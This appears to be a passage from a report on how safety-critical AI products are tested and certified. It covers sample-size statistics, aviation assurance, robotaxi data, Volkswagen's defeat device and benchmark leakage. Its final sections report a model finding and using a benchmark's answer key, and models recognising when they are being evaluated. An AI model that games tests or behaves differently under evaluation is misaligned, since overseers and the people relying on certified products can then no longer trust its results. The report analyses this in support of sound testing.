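|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, travel planner | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 | 2.88 |
| B, television guide | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 | 4.29 |
| C, meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 | 6.30 |

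NIST warns against comparing the applications with each other because they did different tasks. Comparing the levels for one application is more useful, although each level used different questions. The travel planner looked better on the fixed prompts than at the other two levels, while the meal planner looked worse. A laboratory that used only fixed prompts would have got a poor idea of how either performed with people. In all three examples the overall score equals the worst of the three levels, so a good result at one level can't offset a bad one at another.

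The results also suggest that users' opinions are not enough. In field testing of the travel planner, the testers' answers produced a risk score of 1.67, compared with 3.06 for the annotators' labels. The scores come from different questions, but people planning a trip may well miss an invented detail. Annotators also had trouble judging whether an application had broken its rules. In the labels that NIST lists as non-calibrated, 111 of their 741 answers to that question were "unable to determine".

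The pilot demonstrated a method but did not establish that any application was safe. NIST has not yet added estimates of measurement uncertainty, so some differences between levels could be due to chance.

### Singapore's pilot and automated graders

Singapore's AI Verify Foundation ran a testing pilot with applications that companies and public bodies already had a use for. The foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* lists 17 organisations that used generative AI and worked with 16 specialist testers. The applications included tools that summarised medical reports, helped people use industrial manuals and gave road-safety advice, and these roughly resemble the three invented products. Fifteen of the 17 involved summarising text, and 12 had a human in the loop.

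Its first lesson was to test what matters in each context. For the discharge tool, that means more testing of medicine lists than of offensive language. The second was that no organisation had suitable test data ready, so people had to create realistic, hostile and unusual cases, often with help from AI.

The foundation also advises testers to examine intermediate steps as well as the final output. This would help them find out why the struck-through medicines appeared in the summaries as if they were current. A tester who saw only the summary might blame the base model. If the tester also examined the text that the record connector passed to the model, they would find that the strikethrough was already missing.

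Human grading is too slow for large tests, so testers often need an automated grader, such as a language model, which they have to design carefully and calibrate against human judgements. The foundation adds that a simpler method is sometimes cheaper and faster than a language model. For example, an ordinary program can check whether a dose matches the record, but testers may need a language model to judge whether an explanation is misleading.

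To calibrate a grader, pharmacists could mark a sample of statements without seeing its marks. Let s be the share of real errors that the grader flags and f the share of correct statements that it flags wrongly. If it flags a share q of all statements, the estimated true error rate is

p = (q − f) / (s − f).

If the grader flags 6 per cent of statements, catches 80 per cent of real errors and wrongly flags 3 per cent of correct statements, the true error rate is about 3.9 per cent and nearly half of the flags are false alarms. The correction works only if the calibration sample resembles the rest of the test. A laboratory would have to repeat the calibration for maintenance manuals, because a grader that detects wrong doses may miss wrong torque values.

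### What clinical trials add

Most product tests check whether a product meets a requirement. A clinical trial compares outcomes for people who receive a treatment with outcomes for a *control group*, who receive something else or nothing. In a randomised trial, people are assigned to these groups at random, so the groups are similar on average, even in ways that nobody measured.

Suppose 8 per cent of a hospital's patients go home with a medication error before it introduces the discharge tool, and 6 per cent do a year later. If the hospital also hired more pharmacists that year, the rate on wards without the tool might have fallen to 6.5 per cent. A randomised comparison of wards would then put the tool's effect at only half a percentage point, not the two points suggested by the before-and-after figures.

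Trials can also show that a product achieves its technical aim without helping anyone. In the late 1980s, doctors gave heart attack survivors certain drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, which were associated with sudden death. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial found that patients on two of these drugs died more often than patients on a placebo. A discharge tool could likewise write summaries that are more complete but so long that family doctors miss the change of medicine.

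A trial of the tool should probably assign whole wards at random, because a doctor who uses it for one patient may start writing differently for the next. The doctors would know whether they were using it, but the pharmacists who count errors would not need to know which group each summary came from.

Not every AI product needs a randomised trial; a laboratory can check a torque figure against the manual without one. Randomisation becomes important when the maker claims its product improves people's health or decisions, or when the safety argument depends on how users behave. For the in-car assistant, researchers could randomly assign drivers to use either the assistant or the printed handbook, and record who stops for a red warning light. They would do this in a simulator because creating the same danger on a public road would be unethical.

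Trials are slow enough that the maker may have replaced the base model before the results arrive. A regulator could reserve trials for questions that cheaper tests can't answer, such as whether doctors check drafts less carefully after several months of using the tool.

### What the sectors can reuse

A shared platform can reuse much of the software around a test. The test runner sends each item to the product and collects the answer. The log records the versions, settings, inputs and intermediate steps. Grading software applies a scoring rule and passes doubtful cases to people. The three products could also use the same format for scenarios, although the contents would differ:

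| Field | Discharge tool | Maintenance assistant | In-car assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| User and setting | Junior doctor at the end of a shift | Mechanic beside an open engine | Driver on a motorway |
| Source | Record with two doses of a blood thinner | Manual covering two engine variants | Handbook and a red oil-pressure light |
| Request | Draft the summary | Give the torque for this bolt | Can I drive home? |
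| Correct response | Show the conflict and choose neither dose | Ask which variant it is | Tell the driver to stop safely and turn off the engine |
| Details to vary | Length of the record, abbreviations | Revision of the manual, part number | Noise, accent, wording |

Besides the test material, each sector has to supply its own equipment, such as a copy of a hospital record system or a noisy car cabin, and people to act as users. Each simulator also needs its own validation, since evidence that a synthetic patient record is realistic does not show that a simulated motorway is.

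### A test plan for the hospital tool

Testers could try the discharge tool in each setting, in order of increasing risk to patients. The next section covers how many cases each stage needs.

| Stage | What the testers do | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Fixed records | Run the tool on records with known correct medicine lists, including conflicting doses and missing pages | Errors are within the regulator's limit |
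| 2. Simulation and hostile tests | Vary the length, wording and layout of synthetic records, and hide instructions in the text | Synthetic and real records give similar error rates, and no hidden instruction changes a medicine |
| 3. Training room | Ask doctors to check drafts with planted errors, under time pressure and interruptions | Doctors catch as many errors as the safety argument assumes |
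| 4. Silent running | Let the tool draft from live records at each hospital, while doctors write their own summaries without seeing the drafts | Pharmacists find no new type of serious error |
| 5. Supervised use | Introduce the tool on randomly chosen wards, with a pharmacist checking each summary before it goes out | Patients on these wards have no more medication errors than patients on other wards |
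| 6. Routine use | Remove the extra check gradually, sample summaries and collect reports from family doctors | Errors stay within the limit |

Alongside these stages, an auditor would examine how the maker investigates faults and controls changes. If a later stage reveals a new problem, the testers should add it as a scenario to the first two stages.

Silent running would probably have exposed the struck-through medicines before any patient was affected, because it uses the hospital's own record system. It can't show whether doctors would have noticed the error, since they never see the drafts. The training room gives some evidence of this, but doctors may become less careful once the tool has been right for weeks. The hospital could therefore plant occasional errors in drafts during supervised use, with the doctors' general consent. The software would have to block those summaries until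 somebody removed the errors.

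## Working out how much testing is enough

The discharge tool can leave the first stage of its test plan once its errors are within the regulator's limit. Passing a short test is poor evidence of this. A tool that makes a harmful omission in 1 of every 1,000 summaries has a 90 per cent chance of completing 100 cases without one. The laboratory therefore has to work out, before testing starts, how many error-free cases to require.

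### Counting clean cases

A *zero-failure test* is a run of trials with no failures, used to put an upper limit on the failure rate. If a tool fails at rate p and the cases are independent, the chance of n clean cases in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The laboratory wants a tool at the limit to have no more than a 5 per cent chance of this, so it sets (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and solves for n:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p).

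For a limit of 1 in 1,000, this comes to 2,995 clean cases. The formula simplifies to n ≈ 3/p, or 3,000 cases here, because ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is about −p when p is small. If a pharmacist needs ten minutes to check each summary, the test takes about 500 hours. A limit of 1 in 10,000 would take about 5,000 hours.

Statisticians call this result "95 per cent confidence". It means that a tool at or above the limit would pass the test at most one time in 20, not that a tool that passes has a 95 per cent chance of being within the limit.

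The test is also hard on good tools. One that fails once in 10,000 summaries, ten times better than required, still has a 26 per cent chance of at least one failure in 2,995 cases. The laboratory can avoid rejecting so many good tools by allowing a few failures and running more cases. If it allows two, it needs the n for which a tool at the limit has only a 5 per cent chance of two failures or fewer:

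Σₖ₌₀² C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ = 0.05.

That gives about 6,300 cases, and the good tool now passes 97 per cent of the time. But the laboratory must choose the number of permitted failures in advance. If it plans for none, but extends the test after one failure and again after a second, a tool exactly at the limit has about a 9 per cent chance of passing instead of 5.

An imperfect grader increases the number of test cases needed. If an automated grader misses a fifth of harmful omissions, a tool that fails once in 1,000 summaries appears to fail only 0.8 times in 1,000, and the laboratory needs about 3,740 clean cases. The grader's catch rate is also uncertain. If it found 40 of 50 planted omissions, its true rate could plausibly be as low as 66 per cent, which would raise the number of clean cases needed to about 4,540.

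Summaries from the same ward are usually not independent, because its doctors share abbreviations, templates and habits. A common correction multiplies the required number of summaries by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number taken from each ward and ρ measures how far summaries from one ward tend to fail together. With 30 summaries per ward and a ρ of 0.05, the multiplier is 2.45. Taking five per ward lowers it to 1.2, but the laboratory then needs about 720 wards. If ρ were 1, a ward's summaries would all pass or all fail, and extra summaries from that ward would add no information.

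| Test of the discharge tool (limit 1 in 1,000, 95 per cent confidence) | Cases needed |
|---|---|
| No failures, perfect grader, independent cases | 2,995 |
| One failure allowed | About 4,740 |
| Two failures allowed | About 6,300 |
| No failures seen by a grader that misses a fifth of them | About 3,740 |
| No failures, 30 cases from each ward, ρ = 0.05 | About 7,340 |
| The same wards and the imperfect grader | About 9,170 |

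All these figures assume that the laboratory draws its cases at random from real use. Suppose one stay in ten produces a record of more than 40 pages, and the tool makes a harmful omission in one in 50 of those. Its overall failure rate is then at least 1 in 500, twice the limit. A laboratory that tests only shorter records will not discover this, however many it tests.

### Test miles and robotaxis

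In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, an American research institute, applied the same formula to self-driving cars. Human drivers in the United States were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95 per cent confidence that its cars do no worse, a company would need to drive them 275 million miles without a death, which would take a fleet of 100 cars 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. To show that its cars are 20 per cent safer than human drivers, with a good chance of passing the test if they really are, the company would need about 11 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before putting them on the market.

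Robotaxi operators have since collected much of this mileage by carrying passengers. In a 2025 paper in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo, the largest American operator, compared the company's crash rates over 56.7 million driverless miles with those of human drivers in the same cities. Waymo's cars had 85 per cent fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries (95 per cent confidence interval: 39 to 99 per cent) and 92 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. By September 2025 Waymo's published figures covered 127 million miles and showed a reduction of about 90 per cent in serious-injury crashes.

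These results are consistent with RAND's calculation, which concerned deaths. Injuries are about 70 times as common, so RAND's equivalent figure for them was only 3.9 million miles. Waymo's evidence on injuries is therefore strong, but applying it to deaths requires assuming that deaths fall along with injuries. Waymo's cars have also been involved in a fatal crash. In January 2025 a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, and a person in another car died. Nobody blamed the Waymo, but RAND's requirement of 275 million miles assumes no deaths. If a regulator counts every death in a crash involving one of the cars, a single death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles.

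Waymo's own staff did the analysis, although outsiders can check much of it because US operators must report crashes to NHTSA. The mileage also combines several years of software versions, so if a recent update introduced a fault, most of the miles were driven without it.

Safety results based on fewer miles are less reliable. Cruise, a driverless-car company owned by General Motors, reported in 2023 that over its cars' first million driverless miles, they had 65 per cent fewer collisions than human ride-hail drivers. Human drivers would be expected to cause about 0.01 deaths over that distance, so the comparison could not show whether Cruise's cars had fewer fatal crashes than human drivers would.

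### One failure in a billion hours

For a failure that could destroy an aircraft, testing against the limit of one in a billion per flight hour would take 3 billion hours. A thousand aircraft flying without a break would need more than 340 years. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argued more generally that testing can't measure failure rates this low in any practical length of time, and showed that the obvious ways around the problem don't work.

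One approach was to extrapolate using a "reliability growth" model. The time between failures grows as programmers find and fix faults, and the model projects that trend forward. Butler and Finelli found that such models would still need impractically long tests to support a failure probability near one in a billion.

Another was redundancy. If three teams write the same program separately and each version fails once in 100,000 hours, two of them should almost never fail together, provided their failures are independent. In an experiment that John Knight and Nancy Leveson published in 1986, 27 versions of one program failed on the same inputs far more often than independence would predict, because different programmers made mistakes on the same difficult cases. Measuring how often versions fail together would again take billions of hours for a target this low. Shared failures are a greater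 concern with language models than with separately written programs, because developers often train the models on much of the same text. A second model that checks the maintenance assistant's answers may well make the same mistake in reading a torque table.

### What aviation checks instead

Aviation avoids this problem by relying on careful software development rather than a measured failure rate. Zietsman (2026), in *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness*, explains that at the strictest level of the DO-178C standard, developers must trace every system requirement through more detailed requirements to the code and its tests, and trace every piece of code back to a requirement. Code that serves no requirement counts against the developer even if it works correctly.

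The standard also requires *structural coverage*. Developers run the tests they wrote from the requirements and record which parts of the code the tests execute. If no test reaches a branch for very low oil temperature, for example, the developers have to find out whether the tests are incomplete, a requirement is missing or the branch shouldn't be there.

No calculation connects these activities to a rate of one failure in a billion hours, so the case for them rests on the safety record. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) cites a 2011 paper by John Rushby for the statement that no commercial crash has been attributed to a failure in software certified under this standard. But careful development can't make up for a bad requirement. The 737 MAX's flight-control software, for example, largely did what Boeing had specified.

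Neither traceability nor coverage works well for a neural network. Nobody writes a requirement for each of its numerical weights, and an inspector can't look at a weight and say what it is for. Coverage is even less useful. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so a single test case can achieve 100 per cent coverage. Asking the maintenance assistant one question about a bolt would cover its model without showing how it would answer the next question.

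### Learning assurance and the aviation standard

EASA's alternative is *learning assurance*, which is planned work to find and correct errors in how a model learns, until there is adequate confidence that it meets its requirements and handles new inputs. Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V, with requirements going down one side and the matching tests coming up the other. EASA adds a second V for the model, making a W. In the second V, developers specify what data the operating conditions require, check the data, train the model and test it on data they kept separate. They must also be able to trace each version of the model to the data and settings that produced it.

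One objective is a *generalisation bound*, a mathematical limit on how much worse the model could do on new data than on the data it learned from. *MLEAP Final report* (Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues) describes a two-year project for EASA that tested methods for meeting such objectives. The team used three aviation tasks: transcribing air traffic controllers' speech, finding damage on aircraft and avoiding collisions between drones. It identified more than 15 factors that affect whether a dataset is complete and representative, but none of the methods it tested could isolate even a few of them. The methods helped to organise the work, but experts still had to judge the results. Some proposed measures of generalisation correlated negatively with it.

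EASA and the FAA both want a common industry standard. A joint committee of two standards bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE, has been working on one since 2019, numbered ARP6983 and ED-324. The standard's first issue covers only models that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before use, according to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation of the draft. It goes no higher than design assurance level C and leaves out human factors and information security. The first ballot drew about 1,800 comments. The committee then hoped to publish in June 2026, but the working group's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still lists the standard as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026.

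EASA likewise said it would at first accept no learned components at levels A or B. Bezzecchi and colleagues attribute the restriction to limited experience and a lack of accepted methods. The restriction also begins roughly where direct testing stops being practical. Level C covers failures that are allowed no more than once in 100,000 flight hours. If that limit applied to a learned component, showing that the component met it would take 300,000 hours of testing without a failure, which 100 simulators could run in about four months. At level B, the same simulators would need more than 30 years.

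The two regulators disagree about what the standard should emphasise. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA is concerned about the standard's focus on the development process and wants more evaluation of the finished model, including its expected error and its sensitivity to small changes in the input. That would raise the question of sample size again. The FAA has already agreed on a method of compliance for one small neural network, a Collins Aerospace function that recommends a cruising altitude. Collins chose this function because a bad recommendation would do little harm and the pilot makes the decision. Its evidence included test results and descriptions of the operating conditions, data and training.

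EASA's rules are also unfinished. The agency published its first proposal in November 2025. Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that comments closed in March and that EASA still had not responded to them in September. A second proposal will apply the general requirements to particular parts of aviation. In June, EASA (2026) also released a draft third issue of its guidance for comment. The draft extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, and to systems that may work without a person present.

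The maintenance assistant falls outside most of this because it isn't aircraft equipment and its base model learned mainly by predicting text, not from labelled examples. But EASA (2026), in a paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, addresses AI tools used by approved organisations, which include repair firms. In EASA's view, a tool may need no qualification if somebody fully and independently verifies its output. A mechanic who looks up every torque value in the manual would meet this condition, but would have little reason to use the assistant. If people rely on the output in safety-related work without such a check, EASA says the tool should be qualified to a level that matches the risk.

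### Ways to need fewer tests

A laboratory can find faults with fewer tests by concentrating on rare and difficult cases. Suppose stays of more than a month make up 5 per cent of discharges, and the tool makes harmful omissions in one in 100 of these and none of the others. A tester would need an average of 2,000 randomly chosen cases to find the first failure, but only 100 if every case were a long stay.

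Concentrating on hard cases is less useful for proving a low overall rate. If the regulator allots half of the 1-in-1,000 limit to long stays, 299 clean cases are enough to show that long stays keep within their half. The laboratory also needs about 5,690 clean cases to show that the remaining 95 per cent of discharges keep within theirs, so the total is twice that of the simple random test. Concentrating on hard cases reduces the total only if the laboratory has some other reason to trust the tool on easy ones.

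Shuo Feng, Henry Liu and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2023 that training simulated drivers to make dangerous moves at critical moments sped up the testing of an automated vehicle by a factor of 1,000 to 100,000. To estimate the real crash rate, they weighted each simulated crash by how often its events happen on real roads divided by how often they happened in the simulation. If real drivers cut in dangerously ten times as often as the traffic data suggest, the estimated risk from those cut-ins will be a tenth of the true risk.

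Earlier evidence can also replace some of the test cases. In one simple Bayesian method, which combines earlier beliefs with new results, the laboratory counts earlier evidence as a number of clean cases already seen. If version 3.1 of the discharge tool passed 2,000 random cases and the regulator gives half credit for them, version 3.2 needs 1,995 more. The half credit has no mathematical justification. The new version might behave identically, or a reworded instruction might make it omit every medicine taken only when needed.

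Prior evidence is also weakest where it would reduce testing the most. Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, of City University in London, showed in 1993 that if all we know about a program is that it has run for a certain time without failing, it has about a 50% chance of running that long again without failing. Anyone who wants to be confident that a program will run for a billion hours without failing, after testing it for a thousand, must have been nearly as confident before the test.

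A more promising approach is to limit what the AI can do. For example, an ordinary program could compare each draft discharge summary with the hospital's medicines chart and block the draft if a medicine is missing. If the program catches 95 per cent of omissions, the language model can omit a medicine in up to 1 in 50 drafts and the combination will still meet the limit of 1 in 1,000. Showing this takes 149 drafts with no omissions and 59 planted omissions, all of which the program must catch, for a total of 208 cases instead of 2,995. The smaller number is enough only if the planted omissions resemble real ones. If a doctor never entered a medicine on the chart, the model will probably omit it and the program can't detect the omission.

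Engineers can test every case when a problem is small enough. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) did this in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* for experimental systems that advise aircraft how to avoid each other. The correct advice already exists in a table, but the full table for the real system is far too large for current aircraft computers. A neural network can reproduce most of a table in much less space. They tested their networks on every entry, and the best designs got at least 97 per cent right. The team then stored the exceptions in a small table that the system consults first. Together, the network and the small table give the correct answer for every point in the original table and take up between a tenth and a thousandth of the space. This guarantee covers only those points, so the system also needs a rule for situations that fall between them.

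The method won't work for free text, because nobody can list every possible patient record. Part of it could still work for the maintenance assistant. If the model only identifies the bolt and the aircraft variant, and ordinary software copies the torque from the manual, the assistant can't give a torque that isn't in the manual. The model could still misidentify the bolt or variant, and the laboratory would need to test for that.

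### Safety cases

A maker can combine these different kinds of evidence in a safety case. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides a safety case into claims, evidence and the arguments that connect them. The top claim for the discharge tool might be that fewer than one patient in 10,000 goes home with a harmful omission. This would rest on the claims that the tool makes such omissions in fewer than 1 in 1,000 drafts, that doctors catch nine in ten of them, and that the record connector passes on the complete record. Clean test cases would support the claim about drafts, the planted errors in the training room would support the one about doctors, and conventional software tests would support the one about the connector.

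Writing the argument out this way makes it easier for reviewers to challenge. For example, they can ask why the doctors' average catch rate should apply to the particular omissions the tool makes.

Lee and colleagues explain why the classical form of safety case suits AI poorly. In that form, engineers argued from a fixed design whose ways of failing they could list. With AI, however, developers often discover what a language model can do only after training it, there may be no agreed correct answer to test against, and a supplier may change the model without telling the company that wrote the safety case. Lee and colleagues suggest tying claims to measurements that the company keeps up to date.

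A safety case can also become paperwork that supports a conclusion everyone has already accepted. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people aboard died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the aircraft's safety case, prepared by BAE Systems, missed serious fire hazards. Many of those involved had assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years. A shared platform that accepts safety cases would need reviewers who are assigned to look for evidence against the claims and have time to do it.

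### Levy and Perl's two-stage framework

Levy and Perl, of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, propose a way to certify an AI system against a numerical limit without examining its internal workings. First, a public authority sets the acceptable failure probability and the range of disturbances the system must tolerate, such as glare on a camera or different wordings of a question. The developer then uses statistical tools to calculate an upper bound on the failure rate, and the system passes if that bound is within the limit. The limit is public from the start, which is an advantage over assessments in which a company documents its procedures but nobody states what failure rate is acceptable.

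The second stage depends on a tool called RoMA. It takes one input, such as a picture of a pedestrian, and makes many slightly altered copies. For each copy, it records the network's confidence in the most likely wrong answer. If these scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), RoMA can use their average and spread to calculate how often a score would be high enough to cause an error. An extension, gRoMA, repeats the process for randomly chosen inputs of the same kind and averages the results.

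Assuming that the scores follow a normal curve (bell curve) allows RoMA to estimate very low failure rates from a small sample. Suppose 1,000 disturbed pictures give wrong-answer scores with an average of 0.20 and a standard deviation of 0.05, and the system makes an error when the score reaches 0.50. That threshold is six standard deviations above the average, which a normal curve reaches about one time in a billion. Without an assumption about the curve's shape, the same average and spread are compatible with a failure rate as high as 1 in 37. RoMA checks the shape with a standard statistical test and rescales the scores if they fail it. But 1,000 scores contain almost no information about events much rarer than 1 in 1,000, which are the ones that matter here.

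RoMA has given good results on small networks. On collision-avoidance networks with 300 neurons, its estimates were within 1 per cent of the exact answer and took less than 16 minutes, whereas the exact method took hours. RoMA is harder to apply to language models. When researchers imitated typing errors by changing single characters, the scores often failed the test for normality even after rescaling, and Levy and Perl accept that the formal guarantee then no longer holds.

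They add that the estimates stayed accurate to within 0.17 percentage points of the true value. That error is too large for the discharge tool, because it equals 1.7 cases in 1,000 and the limit is 1 in 1,000. They also suggest switching to disturbances that do produce normal scores, such as replacing words with synonyms. But doctors make typing errors, and a certificate that excluded those errors would be of little use on a ward.

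Levy and Perl illustrate the framework with an automatic braking system and a limit of one failure in a billion hours, but they leave a trial on a deployed system to future work. They say the developer can calculate the sample size in advance from Hoeffding's inequality, a formula for how far an average may stray from the true value, which they acknowledge is conservative. They don't give the sample size, but for a margin of one in a billion at 99 per cent confidence it is about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ randomly chosen pictures, compared with 4.6 billion for a zero-failure test. Even for the discharge tool's limit of 1 in 1,000, at 95 per cent confidence, Hoeffding's inequality requires about 1.5 million cases, while the zero-failure formula requires 2,995 and doesn't assume a bell curve.

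## Keeping products from being built to pass the test

A run of 2,995 clean cases supports a limit of 1 in 1,000 only if the discharge tool handles test records the way it handles real ones. A maker can undermine this by *cheating*, or deliberately producing a result it knows to be false. For instance, it might send the laboratory's records to a slower, more careful model than the one hospitals get. In *honest optimisation*, the maker improves whatever the test measures and neglects the rest, without deceiving anyone. If the laboratory checks only medicines, the maker has little reason to work on follow-up appointments. A product may also *behave differently when tested* without anyone planning it. A language model that met many benchmarks in training may respond differently to a tidy, invented patient record than to a real one.

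These problems need different remedies. The threat of a fine may deter a developer from cheating, but it does little when the developer doesn't know that its model behaves differently during tests.

### Volkswagen's diesel cars

In 2006 Volkswagen was designing a diesel engine for the United States, where much stricter limits on nitrogen oxides (NOx), a group of harmful exhaust gases, were about to apply. Supervisors realised that they could not build a diesel that met the limits and also attracted enough buyers, so their engineers wrote software to detect when a car was undergoing an emissions test. Volkswagen admitted this in a statement of facts attached to its 2017 plea agreement with the US Justice Department.

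Regulators measured emissions while the car ran on rollers, called a dynamometer, and followed a published schedule of speeds. Volkswagen's software recognised that schedule and ran the emissions controls in full during the test. On the road it cut them back, and NOx emissions rose to as much as 35 times the limit. Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests* quotes an Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) violation notice that lists the software's inputs as steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure.

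Some Volkswagen engineers objected in 2006, but a supervisor told them to continue and, in effect, not to get caught. In 2012 parts began to fail in customers' cars. Engineers suspected that the cars were staying in test mode on the road, which strained the exhaust system. They made the software better at detecting tests by having it check the steering angle, because the steering wheel stays still during a dynamometer test. Volkswagen added this check to cars it had already sold through an update that it told regulators would improve the cars.

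The researchers who made the discovery were not looking for fraud. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, wanted to show European lawmakers that low-NOx diesels were feasible, according to a timeline from CAFEE (2019), the West Virginia University centre it hired. *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) reports tests of three diesel cars driven over five routes in California with measuring equipment on board. California's air regulator also tested the two Volkswagens among them on its dynamometer.

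| Car | Laboratory NOx (limit about 0.043 g/km) | NOx on the road |
|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen Jetta | 0.022 g/km | 15 to 35 times the limit |
| Volkswagen Passat | 0.016 g/km | 5 to 20 times the limit |
| BMW X5 | Not part of the comparison | Within the limit, except about 10 times on a hilly rural route |

The team also drove the Passat nearly 4,000 km between California and Washington State. It averaged 0.26 g/km, six times the limit and about 16 times its laboratory result. The engines were warm in the road tests, which should have made the cars cleaner than in a laboratory test with a cold start. Thompson and colleagues warned against generalising from three cars, and their measurements did not show what caused the gap.

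Regulators needed more than another year to get the explanation. Volkswagen blamed driving patterns and technical problems, while the California regulator ran more tests and asked increasingly specific questions. In March 2015 the California regulator approved a larger Audi engine after false assurances from the company. The regulators then threatened to refuse certification for the 2016 models. On 19 August 2015 an employee disobeyed instructions and told the California regulator that the cars treated emissions differently on the dynamometer. Two weeks later Volkswagen admitted using a "defeat device". It had sold about 585,000 affected cars in the United States. Although measurement exposed the gap, the regulators' power to withhold approval probably did more to reveal its cause.

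A week after publicly accusing Volkswagen, the EPA added screening for defeat devices to its checks, according to the EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. It told carmakers that it might test cars under any conditions that could reasonably be expected in normal driving.

In Europe, a working group was already preparing road tests for type approval before the scandal, as ICCT (2014) noted in a study of 15 diesel cars. Since September 2017, new types of car have had to pass a drive of 90 to 120 minutes on urban roads, rural roads and motorways, with no fixed schedule of speeds for software to recognise. The rules at first let cars emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit on the road, but lawmakers have since tightened this allowance. EU rules also require emissions checks on cars already in use. Since September 2020, each member state has had to check at least one vehicle for every 40,000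 newly registered the year before, and the European Commission can fine a manufacturer up to €30,000 per vehicle.

### Crash tests on one side of the car

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund, rates how well new cars protect people in crashes. In 2012 it introduced a "small overlap" test, in which only the driver-side quarter of a car's front hits a barrier at 40 mph. Most models did badly at first because such a crash bypasses a car's main front structure. According to IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016), 13 manufacturers then changed the structure of 97 vehicles, and nearly three-quarters of these earned a good rating.

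IIHS then crashed seven small SUVs with good driver-side ratings on the passenger's side. Only the Hyundai Tucson would have earned a good rating there. The barrier pushed 13 inches further into the Toyota RAV4 than it had on the driver's side, and the door opened. On the Nissan Rogue, the pillar that holds the door hinges tore off. Mueller and Nolan (2016), in *Comparison of vehicle structure and occupant responses*, attribute the lower ratings mainly to this greater intrusion.

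None of this was fraud, as IIHS had encouraged manufacturers to strengthen the driver's side first if that let them improve more models quickly, since every car has a driver but not always a passenger. IIHS (2025) reports that drivers of cars with a good rating in this test are 12 per cent less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of cars with a poor one. The rating was a fair measure of protection for the driver, but a buyer could easily assume that it also covered the front passenger.

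Inspection alone would not have revealed the difference. Two of the SUVs looked symmetrical even without their bumper covers, but the barrier pushed substantially farther into the passenger's side. IIHS also put two cars through its older test, in which 40 per cent of the car's width hits the barrier, and found little difference between the sides. It pointed out that many models are sold worldwide and face that test on the other side in countries that drive on the left. The small overlap test had no such counterpart, because IIHS was the only organisation running it. Laboratories that test the same hazard in different ways can therefore make it harder for manufacturers to design narrowly for any one test.

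IIHS began rating the passenger's side in 2017. Ten of the first 13 midsize cars earned a good rating, according to IIHS's *Ten out of 13 midsize cars earn good ratings* (2017). IIHS had tested different models in 2016, so comparing the two results gives only a rough measure of the improvement. The same pattern has since appeared in the back seat, where IIHS added a dummy in 2022. IIHS (2026) was disappointed that minivans, which makers sell as family cars, still did not protect back-seat passengers well.

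### Leaked questions and selected scores

The internet text in a language model's training data can include test questions with their answers. A model may then reproduce an answer without being able to solve similar problems. This *test leakage* can be unintentional. A model that gets 80 per cent of new questions right will score 86 per cent if 30 per cent of the test questions have leaked and it answers all of those correctly.

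OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of the ability to exploit known software flaws. The company was concerned that material from the test had leaked into the model's training data, so it built a new test from 20 serious, more recently published flaws. Astra still did much better on it than an earlier model, which showed that its ability was real, though leakage may have contributed to the perfect score.

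A model with access to the internet can also find the answers during the test. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) recounts an incident that Anthropic reported in March 2026. While answering questions from BrowseComp, a test of web research, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 worked out which benchmark it was probably facing, found the answer key and used it. Keeping the questions out of the training data would not have prevented this.

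Even when every test is sound, scores can mislead if a maker runs many tests and publishes only the best result. *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a 2025 paper by Shivalika Singh and colleagues, reported that Meta privately tested 27 model variants on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes, before it released Llama 4. The ranking's rules let companies choose which results to publish.

Testing many versions in private would also defeat a zero-failure test. A discharge tool whose failure rate is exactly at the limit has a 5 per cent chance of passing. If its maker privately tests ten equally bad versions, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent. The laboratory report on the passing version would be accurate, but a regulator would also need to know about the other nine.

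### Models that recognise tests

Researchers call a model's ability to distinguish tests from real use *evaluation awareness*, a term that doesn't imply consciousness. Product testers need to know whether signs of a test change the model's output, but developers have more often measured whether the model recognizes the test.

Models commonly recognise that they are being tested. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite work in which Anthropic examined its models' internal activity and found signs of this recognition in about 26 per cent of problems from a coding benchmark and 16 per cent of a test involving destructive actions, but in under 1 per cent of real conversations. Models say they recognise a test less often. Claude Opus 4.7 did so in roughly 9 per cent of transcripts from one evaluation.

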